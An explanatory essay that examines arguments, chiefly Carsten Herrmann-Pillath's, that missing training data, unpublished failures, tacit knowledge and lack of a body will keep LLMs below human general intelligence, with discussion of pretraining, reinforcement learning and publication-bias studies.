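# Arguments that limits on knowledge will keep large language models below human general intelligence

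## The argument and the ideas it relies on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Systems built on LLMs write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and solve mathematical problems that very few people can. Some writers nevertheless argue that these systems cannot surpass human general intelligence, because people know a great deal that nobody has written down, and perhaps a great deal that nobody could write down. On this view, a machine that learns from records would always lack this knowledge.

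Carsten Herrmann-Pillath's blog essay *The limits of knowledge in AI* (February 2026) gives a compact version of this argument. Herrmann-Pillath describes himself as an economist and an expert in Chinese studies by training. According to the University of Erfurt's profile page *Prof. Dr. Carsten Herrmann-Pillath*, he also works in philosophy and studies the "technosphere", the domain of human artefacts that earth scientists set beside the biosphere. In *Meta-Editorial* (2023), he defends an experiment in which a colleague wrote a journal editorial with ChatGPT. In *Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism* (technosphere.blog, 2026), he welcomes AI as a machine that opens the stock of human knowledge to everyone, but he doubts that such a machine can overtake the people whose knowledge it draws on.

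### Four reasons, in ascending order of generality

Herrmann-Pillath concludes that fundamental obstacles prevent AI from reaching a general intelligence that surpasses human capabilities. He limits this claim to current approaches, especially LLMs. He writes that radically different approaches might succeed, but declines to judge them. He gives four reasons for his conclusion, ranked from least to most general.

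He begins with gaps in the training data, which can include only what exists in digital form and is accessible online. He thinks people overestimate how much that covers. As evidence, he offers a small test in which he asked a chatbot about himself and his wife. His passport has the surname he shares with her, but he publishes under the name he had before they married. The chatbot correctly described their research collaboration but reported no known personal relationship.

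Another part of the argument concerns unpublished failures. Researchers publish what worked, but the long series of errors that led to it stays in their private files and memories, even though they use it to decide what to try next. An AI system trained on publications therefore gets the results and only fragments of what went into them.

His third reason is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Herrmann-Pillath, who plays classical guitar, argues that a video of a guitarist does not capture the fine coordination between the two hands, which the player may be unable to describe either. Students learn it through many hours of practice, often with a teacher who demonstrates as much as she explains. He also finds tacit knowledge in the work of an experienced roofer, in the way groups cooperate, and in the firms that make AI chips, whose competitors struggle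 to catch up partly because they lack it.

The most general reason is that AI lacks a body. Herrmann-Pillath takes AI theory to assume that the brain is a kind of computer. He argues instead for embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having and using a body and not on the brain alone. Human nerves extend to the fingertips, and hormones and other fluids constantly change how those nerves work. He concludes that AI cannot have human forms of intelligence as long as it has no human body. He has long held this view of cognition, and *Embodiment, political economy and human flourishing*, which he wrote with Frédéric Basso, builds an account of economic life on it.

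The ranking matters because the reasons differ in what it would take to remove them. More records would fill the gaps in digital sources, and Herrmann-Pillath partly concedes this when he remarks that China might do better than Western democracies because its laws let developers reach more data. He lists these gaps among his "principled limits", but an obstacle that depends on data law is not inherent in the machine. Laboratories could also fill the gap in records of failures by publishing them. On his account, though, even a complete archive would not supply tacit knowledge or a body, because the guitarist's knowledge cannot be put into statements and a body is not a record.

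The reasons also draw on one another. He says that part of what researchers learn from failure is tacit, and he describes tacit knowledge as knowledge that engages the body. By the end of the essay his argument depends mostly on the body, and it does so even more in his August 2026 follow-up, technosphere.blog's *What makes humans special in their relationship with AI?* There he accepts that AI could become human-like if engineers put it into robots, but only to the extent that the robot reproduced the human body, including its chemistry and microbes. He thinks this unlikely. The reasons are still worth testing separately, because a reader who rejects his view of the body can accept the other three. Gaps in the records, for instance, exist whether or not he is right about embodiment.

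Near the end of the essay, Herrmann-Pillath makes two further claims with little argument: that AI only simulates what people do and a simulation will always lag behind the real thing, and that human creativity is unbounded. Other writers have argued for both at length, and they reach the same conclusion without assuming that AI lacks any particular body of knowledge.

### How an LLM-based system comes to know something

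An LLM-based system is an LLM together with what engineers now build around it: search, stored notes, image input, sometimes a robot. Saying that such a system knows something means only that it can use the information or skill in its output. Knowledge can reach the system by four main routes.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. Engineers collect an enormous body of text from websites, books, computer code and other sources, often with images and sound as well, and cut the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it reduces the quantity

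$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to that token after the ones before it. A token to which the network gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the total. One that it put at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The formula contains no facts. But a network that reliably predicts what follows "ethanol boils at" must have something in its weights that does the work of the fact, and the same pressure builds up grammar, styles of argument and the steps of common calculations. The outcome is the base model.

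The worry about missing knowledge applies most directly to this route. If a fact left no trace in the data, encoding it cannot reduce the total, so training does not push the weights to encode it.

**Reinforcement learning (RL)** comes later, usually after a round of training on worked examples. The model makes attempts at a task, people or programs score them, and the weights shift towards what scored well. In one simple version the training program takes an attempt $y$ at a task $x$, gives it a score $r$, and moves the weights in the direction

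$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $b$ is the average score for attempts at that task. Attempts that beat the average become more probable and the rest become less so. Where the scores come from makes a large difference. They may come from people who compare answers, or from a second network trained on such comparisons, and then human judgement sets the standard. They may also come from an automatic check: whether a program passes its tests, say, or whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof. In that case the model can be pushed towards a solution that appears in no human record, and its own failed attempts are part of what it learns from.

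Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. *AI Safety* (barnoldlaw, 2026) reproduces the passage.

**Material supplied in use** reaches the model without any training, so its weights don't change. A user can paste in a contract, a patient's history or a firm's maintenance logs, and the model draws on that text along with everything else in its context, the tokens it can take into account at once. One sentence from Herrmann-Pillath, for example, would have been enough for his chatbot to get the facts of his marriage right. The information is lost when the session ends, unless the surrounding software saves notes and puts them back into the context next time.

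**Tools** also work through the context. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or a calculation. Ordinary software carries out the request and places the result in the context, and the model continues from there. The result can come from an archive or from an instrument. ukkoelhob's *The church might leave the village, not yet* (2026), a comment on the essay, brings up an AI that runs a power grid fitted with many sensors, and asks what kind of body such a system would sense. The sensor readings would give the system information about the world that no person had written down first.

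None of this is continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience while a system is in use, because developers normally freeze the weights before release. The main complaint in the same comment, also posted as a reply to Herrmann-Pillath's essay, is that when a user successfully applies a model's suggestion, the model does not learn directly from that success. Developers can train a later model on records of use, but that process is slower and more selective than an apprentice's learning from a bad joint.

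Of these four routes, Herrmann-Pillath's essay deals with pretraining. He writes throughout of data that developers can access for training, and does not discuss RL, documents that a user supplies, or search. He mentions robots in one sentence, where he says that even an AI-powered robot could not access the tacit knowledge underlying human actions. He knows of other routes, since he describes users who give feedback to AI in the Marx post and reports in *Meta-Editorial* that his colleague spent a year tuning an LLM to his own topics, reading and drafting style, but they play no part in the argument. His reasons may hold for the other routes too, but that has to be shown for each one, since a model can use search to find a fact that is absent from its training data.

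### Knowledge, intelligence and limits

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that people can state in sentences: a date, a theorem, the boiling point of ethanol. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated, or cannot state, in words. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may be responding to signs that she could list if a persistent interviewer questioned her, whereas a guitarist may never manage to list what her fingers do. Knowledge that nobody can describe may still be possible to record, because an instrument can register a movement that the person making it has no words for. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, by Ragnar Fjelland, treats tacit knowledge as something that people can neither articulate nor implement in a computer program. The second claim does not follow from the first and needs its own defence.

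General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The hard part is achieving that breadth. According to the summary that barnoldlaw reproduces, the leading systems of early 2026 performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. By this definition, a system surpasses human general intelligence when it outperforms people across that whole range, by whatever means.

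Herrmann-Pillath shifts from how well AI can perform to what kind of intelligence it can have. He opens with general intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, but the body of his argument is about *human forms* of intelligence, and he grants that AI may achieve other forms. In August he compares a robot's mind to that of an octopus and calls the question of whether AI can become human-like irrelevant. An argument that AI will never think as people do does not by itself show that AI will never outperform them.

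The remaining distinction is between principled limits and other limits. A principled limit follows from what a kind of system is, so more data, computing power or engineering of the same kind would not remove it. The clearest example comes from the theory of computation. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A faster computer would not help, because the proof does not depend on speed.

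Researchers can overcome a technical limit by improving the same approach. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, could take in about two thousand tokens at once, too few for a novel. Within four years Google had a model that could take in a million, and it was still a network trained to predict tokens.

Writers in this debate disagree about which systems are limited in principle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that it is mathematically impossible for any computer to equal human intelligence, because the brain and nervous system form a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such systems in a way that runs on a computer. *Limits of AI* (2024), a student thesis that draws on Kant, confines its conclusion to transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs, but holds that the limits apply however much computing power they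 get. Herrmann-Pillath's version is similarly narrow, which makes it easier to defend than Landgrebe and Smith's but leaves more ways around it.

### Three questions for each reason

For any of the four reasons to support the conclusion, it has to pass three separate tests.

1. *Is the knowledge really out of reach?* The test covers all four routes. It also covers substitutes, since a system may be able to infer, measure or rediscover what nobody told it.
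2. *Would lacking it keep a system below people?* Every person lacks most of what other people know, and some of them are very intelligent all the same. The missing knowledge has to be something that broad competence requires, with nothing else able to do its job.
3. *Would the obstacle survive improvements that keep the present approach?* If it would not, the limit is technical, and the claim becomes a forecast about how soon engineers will deal with it.

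The third test depends on what "the present approach" covers, which Herrmann-Pillath does not define. If it means a bare text predictor, his claim is fairly safe, but developers have already moved beyond that kind of system. If it means any system that contains an LLM, it includes a robot that learns throughout its working life, and he would have to show that such a robot must also fall short. A reasonable middle definition covers what developers now routinely combine: a pretrained network, RL, material supplied during use, and tools. Continual learning and robot bodies are borderline. If only they could remove an obstacle, that obstacle would support his argument under a strict definition of the present approach and count against it under a loose one.

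## Knowledge that never reaches the training data

Herrmann-Pillath's first reason concerns records. Knowledge can fail at many points to become a record that a model learns from. A dairy technician might find, for example, that one bottling line jams on humid mornings unless she runs it slowly for the first ten minutes. For an LLM to learn this in pretraining, someone has to write it down, digitize it and let outsiders read it. A developer then has to keep the text in the training set, and the network has to retain the information.

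### From the factory floor to the weights

The technician may have slipped into the slow start through habit, without ever connecting the jams to the weather. In that case the practice works, but no one at the plant could explain why.

If she did make the connection, she will probably mention it to the next shift rather than write it up. Her maintenance log only has boxes for the fault and the minutes lost, so she records a jam that lasted twelve minutes. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a similar loss at a bank, where a manager senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks her to extend his loan. A bank that wanted to train a model on such meetings might keep the transcript, some financial figures and the outcome of the loan, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. Whoever designs the record decides what matters before training starts. The training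 data also depends on who writes, and according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), younger men produce a disproportionate share of the web text used for training.

A paper log can't become training data unless someone scans it, and nobody has much reason to scan a dairy's downtime records. In a newer plant, workers enter the same information into maintenance software, but nobody outside the firm can access it. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a policy proposal from a US think tank, explains why firms rarely sell such data. Every buyer gets a copy and can resell the information in competition with the seller, which drives down the price.

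Even if the technician posts her trick on a trade forum, it may not reach the training data. The forum's owner may ask AI companies not to collect its pages. To improve their models, developers also discard much of what they do collect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that models trained on carefully selected data often outperform models trained on everything available. A badly spelled post about one machine, with no replies, is likely to be discarded, so filtering that makes a model better in general can also remove local detail like hers.

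### Facts that appear rarely

Even if the post survives the filters, the network may not retain it. Training reduces the total prediction error, so the benefit of encoding a fact depends on how often the fact comes up. If it comes up $n$ times, and encoding it raises the probability of the right token from $p$ to $p'$ each time, the total falls by

$$\Delta L = n \log \frac{p'}{p}.$$

If a fact occurs ten times in the training data, raising the probability the model gives it from one in a hundred to one half reduces the total loss by about 39. If a phrase occurs a billion times, an improvement of only 0.01 per occurrence reduces the loss by ten million. A network has a limited number of weights, and training pushes them much harder towards predicting the phrase than the fact. This is only a tendency, since networks sometimes memorise a passage that appears just a few times.

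The best-known measurements come from the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, in which Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered much more reliably when there were many such documents. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the relevant documents and trained a model again, which showed that the link was causal. Current models are far better, so the size of the effect has probably changed, but developers still use the training objective that produces it.

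Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, reaches a similar conclusion from the statistics of language. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on down to an enormous number of words that hardly ever appear. Rogers therefore reasons that almost any large sample of text will cover the common cases but miss a long tail of rare ones. Developers don't know which rare cases they have missed, so the gaps are hard to close by planning, and developers fix them one at a time as they come to light. The essay gives no measurements of its own.

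### How much text there is, and how much of it is closed

The standard estimate of the supply is now dated. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text more than once.

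Newer figures are rougher. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the training text for LLMs, holds over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts that at more than 100 trillion tokens before cleaning, and says training sets usually contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. IFP lists a larger training set, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 30 trillion. People outside the leading laboratories cannot tell how much of the available text the newest models have used, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing training set sizes for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Its report also cites prominent researchers who believe that the good public text is already used up, and a projection from Epoch that the supply will run out between 2026 and 2032.

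The web keeps growing, but new pages add less human knowledge than their number suggests. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which classified just over half of newly published online content as AI-generated from January 2025 onwards. Such counts depend on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes.

The amount of private data is much larger and much vaguer. IFP estimates that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes, most of it held by firms, governments and individuals, whereas the largest training set it found is about 180 terabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is about a billion to one, well above the million in IFP's title. The ratio is a poor measure of knowledge, because IFP counts every kind of digital data, and an hour of security-camera footage can take up more storage than a shelf of textbooks. The kinds of private data are more informative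 than the total. They include health records, financial transactions, readings from industrial sensors and unpublished research, and organisations check much of this material because they depend on it. None of these sources gives a good estimate of the amount of private text, which would be a fairer comparison.

Site owners are also closing parts of the public web. They use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they don't want. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts an audit of large training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens that these files restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% overall, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used cleaned-up copy of Common Crawl text.

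*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of monitored sites block Common Crawl's crawler. The two samples differ, and the second probably leans towards publishers. If so, the loss is heaviest among sites that pay people to find and check information.

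These percentages measure what site owners request, and a robots.txt file can't enforce those requests. *terms.txt* mentions that in August 2025 the network company Cloudflare caught the AI search firm Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Blocking also doesn't affect copies already collected. If developers did limit themselves to text they are clearly allowed to use, they would have far less. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers gathered 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. That is less than a twentieth of the amount Meta used for Behemoth.

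### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained why so much useful knowledge stays with the people who use it. He was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He was willing to suppose that a well-chosen committee of experts could command the best scientific knowledge, but he distinguished this from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person knows of an idle machine, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover a gap in supplies. A shipper makes his living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships that sail without a fixed schedule. People spend much of their working lives learning such things, after their formal training is over.

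Hayek held that such knowledge cannot reach the planner, because it cannot enter into statistics. Statisticians produce totals by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. No one could learn from a national count of idle machines that one of them is in the next street and free until Thursday. The circumstances also change every day. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage.

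Cosmos Institute applies this to AI to answer writers who think advanced systems could make planning work. It grants that LLMs may already concentrate general, theoretical knowledge very well, but says that they don't capture local knowledge, such as a farmer's knowledge that one corner of a field drains poorly. It adds, from Hayek's later work, that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, when Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay also reports the opposing view of Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who argue that AI can turn local, unspoken knowledge into data through cameras, language and sensors, and that this could erode the traditional advantages of leaving decisions to people on the spot.

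Hayek's point about statistics carries over to LLMs only in part, because a model can read the individual entries, while his planner had to work from totals. His point about time carries over better, since the surplus stock is gone by the time a model with frozen weights comes into use. But an AI system can also use the remedy he proposed. Software connected to a warehouse's live stock list is on the spot in the sense that matters for this decision, and it needs no training to use what it finds there.

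A more basic problem with using Hayek against AI is that his argument applies to people as much as to machines. He says that practically every individual has some advantage over all others, so the cleverest economist lacks the shipper's knowledge just as a chatbot does. He shows that no single mind can hold everything a society knows, which is a reason to doubt that one model could replace all the people who know things locally. His argument doesn't settle whether the model could outperform any one of them if both had the same information. Nobody had the relevant knowledge before the Walkman was launched, so that case is about taking a risk rather than a gap in the records.

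### A marriage that nobody announced

When Herrmann-Pillath tested a chatbot, it missed his marriage because of a failure at the access stage. The earlier stages were no obstacle. Both spouses know about the marriage, and he uses their shared surname with his employer, so some of the evidence is very likely in a database. But nothing public connected that surname with his pen name.

The chatbot reported the public record correctly, and a careful biographer working from the same sources would have written the same. Colleagues and friends do know, but because somebody told them or they were at the wedding, which has nothing to do with how intelligent they are. The example compares a machine that has only public sources with people who have private ones.

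It does support a more modest claim, that a fluent answer about a person can leave out a central fact of his life and give the user little warning of how much is missing. Every person and every workplace has thousands of such facts, so the total gap is very large. But much of it exists because people want privacy. Most people would be alarmed by a chatbot that could use passport and payroll records to tell any stranger who is married to whom.

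Herrmann-Pillath notes in the essay that he has made the fact public by writing it down, and he is curious what will happen. A chatbot with web search could find his post and answer correctly the same day, but a model that learned only from pretraining might still get it wrong years later, because the fact would appear only in his blog post and perhaps a few pages that discuss it.

### What developers can recover

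Much of what pretraining misses exists in some record, and developers have several ways to reach it, of which search is the cheapest. A system that can look a fact up doesn't need to have retained it, so it matters much less if the fact is rare in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying relevant documents reduced their models' dependence on their training data. IFP cites two research systems, RETRO and ATLAS, that drew on a database of text and matched GPT-3's performance with 25 to 50 times fewer weights. Site owners also block search less often than training. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 6.5% of the top million sites blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses to fetch a page at a user's request, and 10.6% blocked its training crawler.

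The same method works on a firm's private files if the firm connects them. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* describes this as the main change since the early models, because the easily available public text has been used up and systems now reach current and private data while in use. OpenMined campaigns for wider data access and gives no measurements of how much this access improves performance.

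A case from lending suggests how valuable closed records can be. The World Economic Forum's *The data AI needs most is the data we protect most closely* describes lenders who used privacy-protecting software to gain access to anonymised grocery purchases, information that shops had but banks did not. The lenders could then score eight million people without a usable credit history, and 3.2 million of them qualified for affordable loans they would otherwise have been refused.

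Developers also pay to use archives. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training, and Stanford HAI reports that Meta was in similar talks with news organisations by mid-2025. These licences restore access to text that had been closed off, but they don't add anything that journalists haven't written down.

Where no text exists, a laboratory can pay someone to produce it. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes how this works now that developers have used nearly all the open web. To make a model competent in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a large amount of data on that subject and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng, who expects rapid progress to continue, calls the process piecemeal and laborious. IFP similarly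 writes that information moves from the minds of paid workers into models slowly, expensively and on a limited scale. This method does capture knowledge that nobody had written down before, but only one subject at a time, and only where someone knew which questions to ask and thought the answers worth paying for. A laboratory may well hire doctors and bankers, but it is unlikely to hire the technician to write about her bottling line.

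The alternative is to record people while they work. *Stages of data gathering for AI training*, a post on a personal blog, predicts that capturing the physical world will be the main source of new data from 2026 on. There is little good public evidence on how much of this recording happens or what models gain from it.

The technician's knowledge would be harder to recover from her own plant's records than it seems. An AI system with the full maintenance log could compare the dates of jams with public weather records and discover that jams cluster on humid mornings, even if nobody had ever noticed. But once she starts running the line slowly, the jams stop, and so do the log entries that would have pointed to what she knows. If the plant also records the line's speed minute by minute, the system could find the slow starts there. If it doesn't, the only way to get the information is to ask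 her, watch her or experiment with the machine.

### Does the knowledge have to come from people?

Rogers thinks that language models cannot do without human contributors. She disputes a popular reading of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods with a lot of computation always end up beating methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. Many people treat LLMs as the best proof of this. Rogers replies that Sutton was talking about the researchers' knowledge, so his argument doesn't rule out relying on knowledge in the training data, which for LLMs was written by other people. Chess and Go programs can easily generate any number of games of consistent quality, whereas text exists only if someone has had a reason to write it. On her account, scaling up LLMs has made the field more dependent on human knowledge, and she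 quotes Sutton as saying that LLMs are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

Rogers argues that models can't supply the missing knowledge by writing their own training text, because synthetic text can improve form but not content. A model can produce endless examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't make up the facts that belong in one. Evidence from pretraining broadly supports her view. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five to ten times, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real data alone. Synthetic data does help after pretraining, including in reinforcement learning and reasoning.

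She limits her claim that the dependence is unavoidable to cases where human knowledge is a large part of what is being modelled, as opposed to cases that involve only physics or abstract logic. Customs, meanings and the location of surplus stock belong to the first group, but a proof does not, since software can check it without consulting anybody. She expects progress to continue as long as people keep contributing, and does not claim that the dependence caps what models can do. She proposes tracing which data a model's output relies on, so that contributors can get credit and have a reason to continue.

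The world also keeps changing, as she points out, so the need for new data is permanent. When the dairy replaces its bottling line, someone will have to learn how the new one behaves in damp weather, though the learner may not have to be a person. A system with the line's sensor readings and permission to vary its speed could run the same trials as the technician, if the dairy would accept some jams.

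## Unpublished failures and learning from error

Herrmann-Pillath's second reason is that researchers constantly learn from their errors but publish very few of them. A system that ran its own trials on the bottling line would likewise learn partly from the jams it caused. He compares the growth of knowledge to evolution, which also advances through chains of errors.

Suppose chemists know two ways to make the same compound. The first has worked 10 times in 100 attempts and the second 10 times in 10. If they publish every success and no failures, the literature will contain ten reports of each method and no evidence that either is better. The chemists know that the second is ten times as likely to work, but neither a model trained on the literature nor a student who reads it can find that out.

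In practice some failures do reach print, and even a few of them help a good deal. Let $p$ be the true success rate of a method, $s$ the share of successes that reach print and $f$ the share of failures that do. The success rate that a reader sees is then

$$p_{\text{seen}} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When $f$ is zero, every method that has ever worked seems to work every time. With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.2$, the first method seems to succeed 25% of the time, when its actual rate is 10%, and the second still seems to succeed every time. The reader overestimates the first method but correctly chooses the second.

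### How many failures go missing

Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits measured values close to those two in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014). Unpublished studies are hard to count because there is usually no list of them, but Franco and colleagues found one in a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass peer review. They traced 221 of its studies and sorted them by result. About six in ten of the studies with strong results had appeared in print, against about two in ten of those with null results, in which the data did not support the hypothesis. Rejection by journals explains little of this gap. For roughly two thirds of the null results, the researchers had never written a paper, so there is none for the developers of a language model to license or collect from the web.

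In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because registered reports include many more replications of earlier work, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas. But it probably explains some of it, since it is hard to believe that psychologists who publish in the ordinary way are right 96% of the time.

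Both papers are about hypothesis tests in social science, where a null result is at least a finished study. A failed synthesis is often just a line in a lab notebook, so $f$ may well be lower in chemistry, though there is no comparable count. Chemists who build prediction models complain about the missing results. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* lists unpublished negative outcomes among the data's known limitations and recommends electronic lab notebooks that store every result in one format. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* attributes the problem to academic careers, which reward big individual findings over methodical teamwork.

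In some other fields, people publish more of their failures. Programmers post broken code and error messages when they ask for help, and open-source projects keep public records of bugs and of every change that was later reversed. An LLM's training data therefore contains far more examples of failure in software than in chemistry.

The bias also misleads people. A chemist new to a field reads the same ten reports of each method, and the only failures she knows about are her own and those that colleagues mention to her. Herrmann-Pillath compares a system that has read everything with the researcher who made the mistakes. Compared with a well-read newcomer, the system lacks very little. But the newcomer will soon make mistakes of her own, and whether an AI system can do the same is a harder question.

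### What models gain from records of failure

If unpublished failures are as valuable as Herrmann-Pillath thinks, a model should improve when researchers supply them. The first well-known test, in 2016, used an older kind of machine learning. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues digitised the reactions in old lab notebooks, including the many that had never led to a publication. They trained a classifier on this data to sort proposed reactions into likely successes and likely failures, then used it to predict conditions under which some untried ingredients would form crystals. The classifier's suggestions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those of experienced chemists.

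This shows that old notebooks contain usable knowledge, but not how much of the advantage came from the failures. Raccuglia and colleagues compared their program with chemists, not with a version trained only on successes.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, came closer to isolating the effect. Their language model reads a reaction's ingredients as a string of symbols and predicts the product. It was pretrained on reactions from US patents, nearly all of them successes. They wanted to improve it on one narrow family of reactions, for which they had 220 successes and 748 failures derived from the predictions of a chemistry program. To imitate a field in which success is rare, they also made a smaller dataset with only 22 of the successes and all of the failures.

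They compared two ways of using the data. In the first, fine-tuning, they trained the language model further on correct examples and ignored the failures. In the second, reinforcement learning, they trained a small classifier to tell successes from failures and used its outputs to score the language model's predictions. With 22 successes, fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged at 54.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 58.6%. With all 220 successes, fine-tuning did better, reaching 68.5% compared with 63.2% for reinforcement learning.

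Training on failures helped when successes were scarce, but the gain was under four points, and results varied by one or two points between random splits of the data. Adding 198 successes produced a gain more than three times as large. The experiment changed the training method as well as the data, so some of the gain from failures may be due to the method. On a second dataset, from real experiments, Toniato and colleagues found a similarly small advantage when successes were scarce, 64.4% against 61.0%.

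How much a model learns from a failure depends on the kind of failure. According to Toniato and colleagues, a model can learn where its predictions go wrong from a reaction that yields an unexpected but sensible product, but it learns very little from a random pairing of ingredients and products. In mathematical reasoning, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. It then trains a model solely to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. These findings fit Herrmann-Pillath's view in one respect, since experts' errors are mostly near misses, the most useful kind, and a laboratory cannot easily replace them with invented ones.

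Chemists have found two ways to work around the lack of published failures. One is to correct for it statistically. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a method that treats published high-yield reactions as successes and unreported reactions as unknown, then identifies likely failures among the unknowns. The researchers tested it by taking complete sets of results and hiding the failures to imitate the literature. The method significantly improved models trained on the remaining data. The other way is to rerun reactions with robots and record every result. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* reports models trained on up to 100,000 automated reactions of one type. In a test of picking promising reactions of a common kind, 87.1% of the models' picks worked, compared with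 60.8% for chemists with doctoral-level training, who presumably had years of their own unpublished failures to learn from.

### Failures that a system makes for itself

The robots suggest a more general reply to Herrmann-Pillath. A system that can make attempts and find out whether they worked doesn't need records of other people's failures, because it produces its own. Reinforcement learning does this on a very large scale, and a single update is simple enough to work through with numbers.

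Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 times 6?" with a single token. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. Here 112 gets 50%, 102 (the correct answer) gets 30%, 92 gets 15% and 108 gets the remaining 5%. The training program draws one answer at random according to these probabilities and gets 112. A checker compares it with the stored solution and returns a score of −1.

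The program now works out how to change the logits. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the direction of the change for a wrong answer $y$:

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \;\;\;\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\pi_v$ its probability. The logit of 112 falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The logit of 102 rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, that of 92 by 0.075 and that of 108 by 0.025. The program adjusts the weights to move the logits in this direction. If it took the whole step, which is far more than real training would do, 112 would fall from 50% to about 41%, while 102 would rise from 30% to 37% and 92 from 15% to 17%. After a few more mistakes of the same sort, 102 becomes the most likely answer, although nobody has shown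 the model that it is correct.

The example also shows a weakness, because the probability taken from 112 goes to the other answers in proportion to what they already have. If the model had given 102 one chance in ten thousand, 102 would gain almost nothing, and training would mainly make other wrong answers more likely until the program happened to draw the right one.

In practice, training compares each attempt's score with the average for its problem, and a common method called GRPO also rescales the difference. If right attempts score +1 and wrong ones −1, and two of eight are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt counts +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5 before rescaling. If all eight are wrong, the average is −1 and every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from its failures on that problem.

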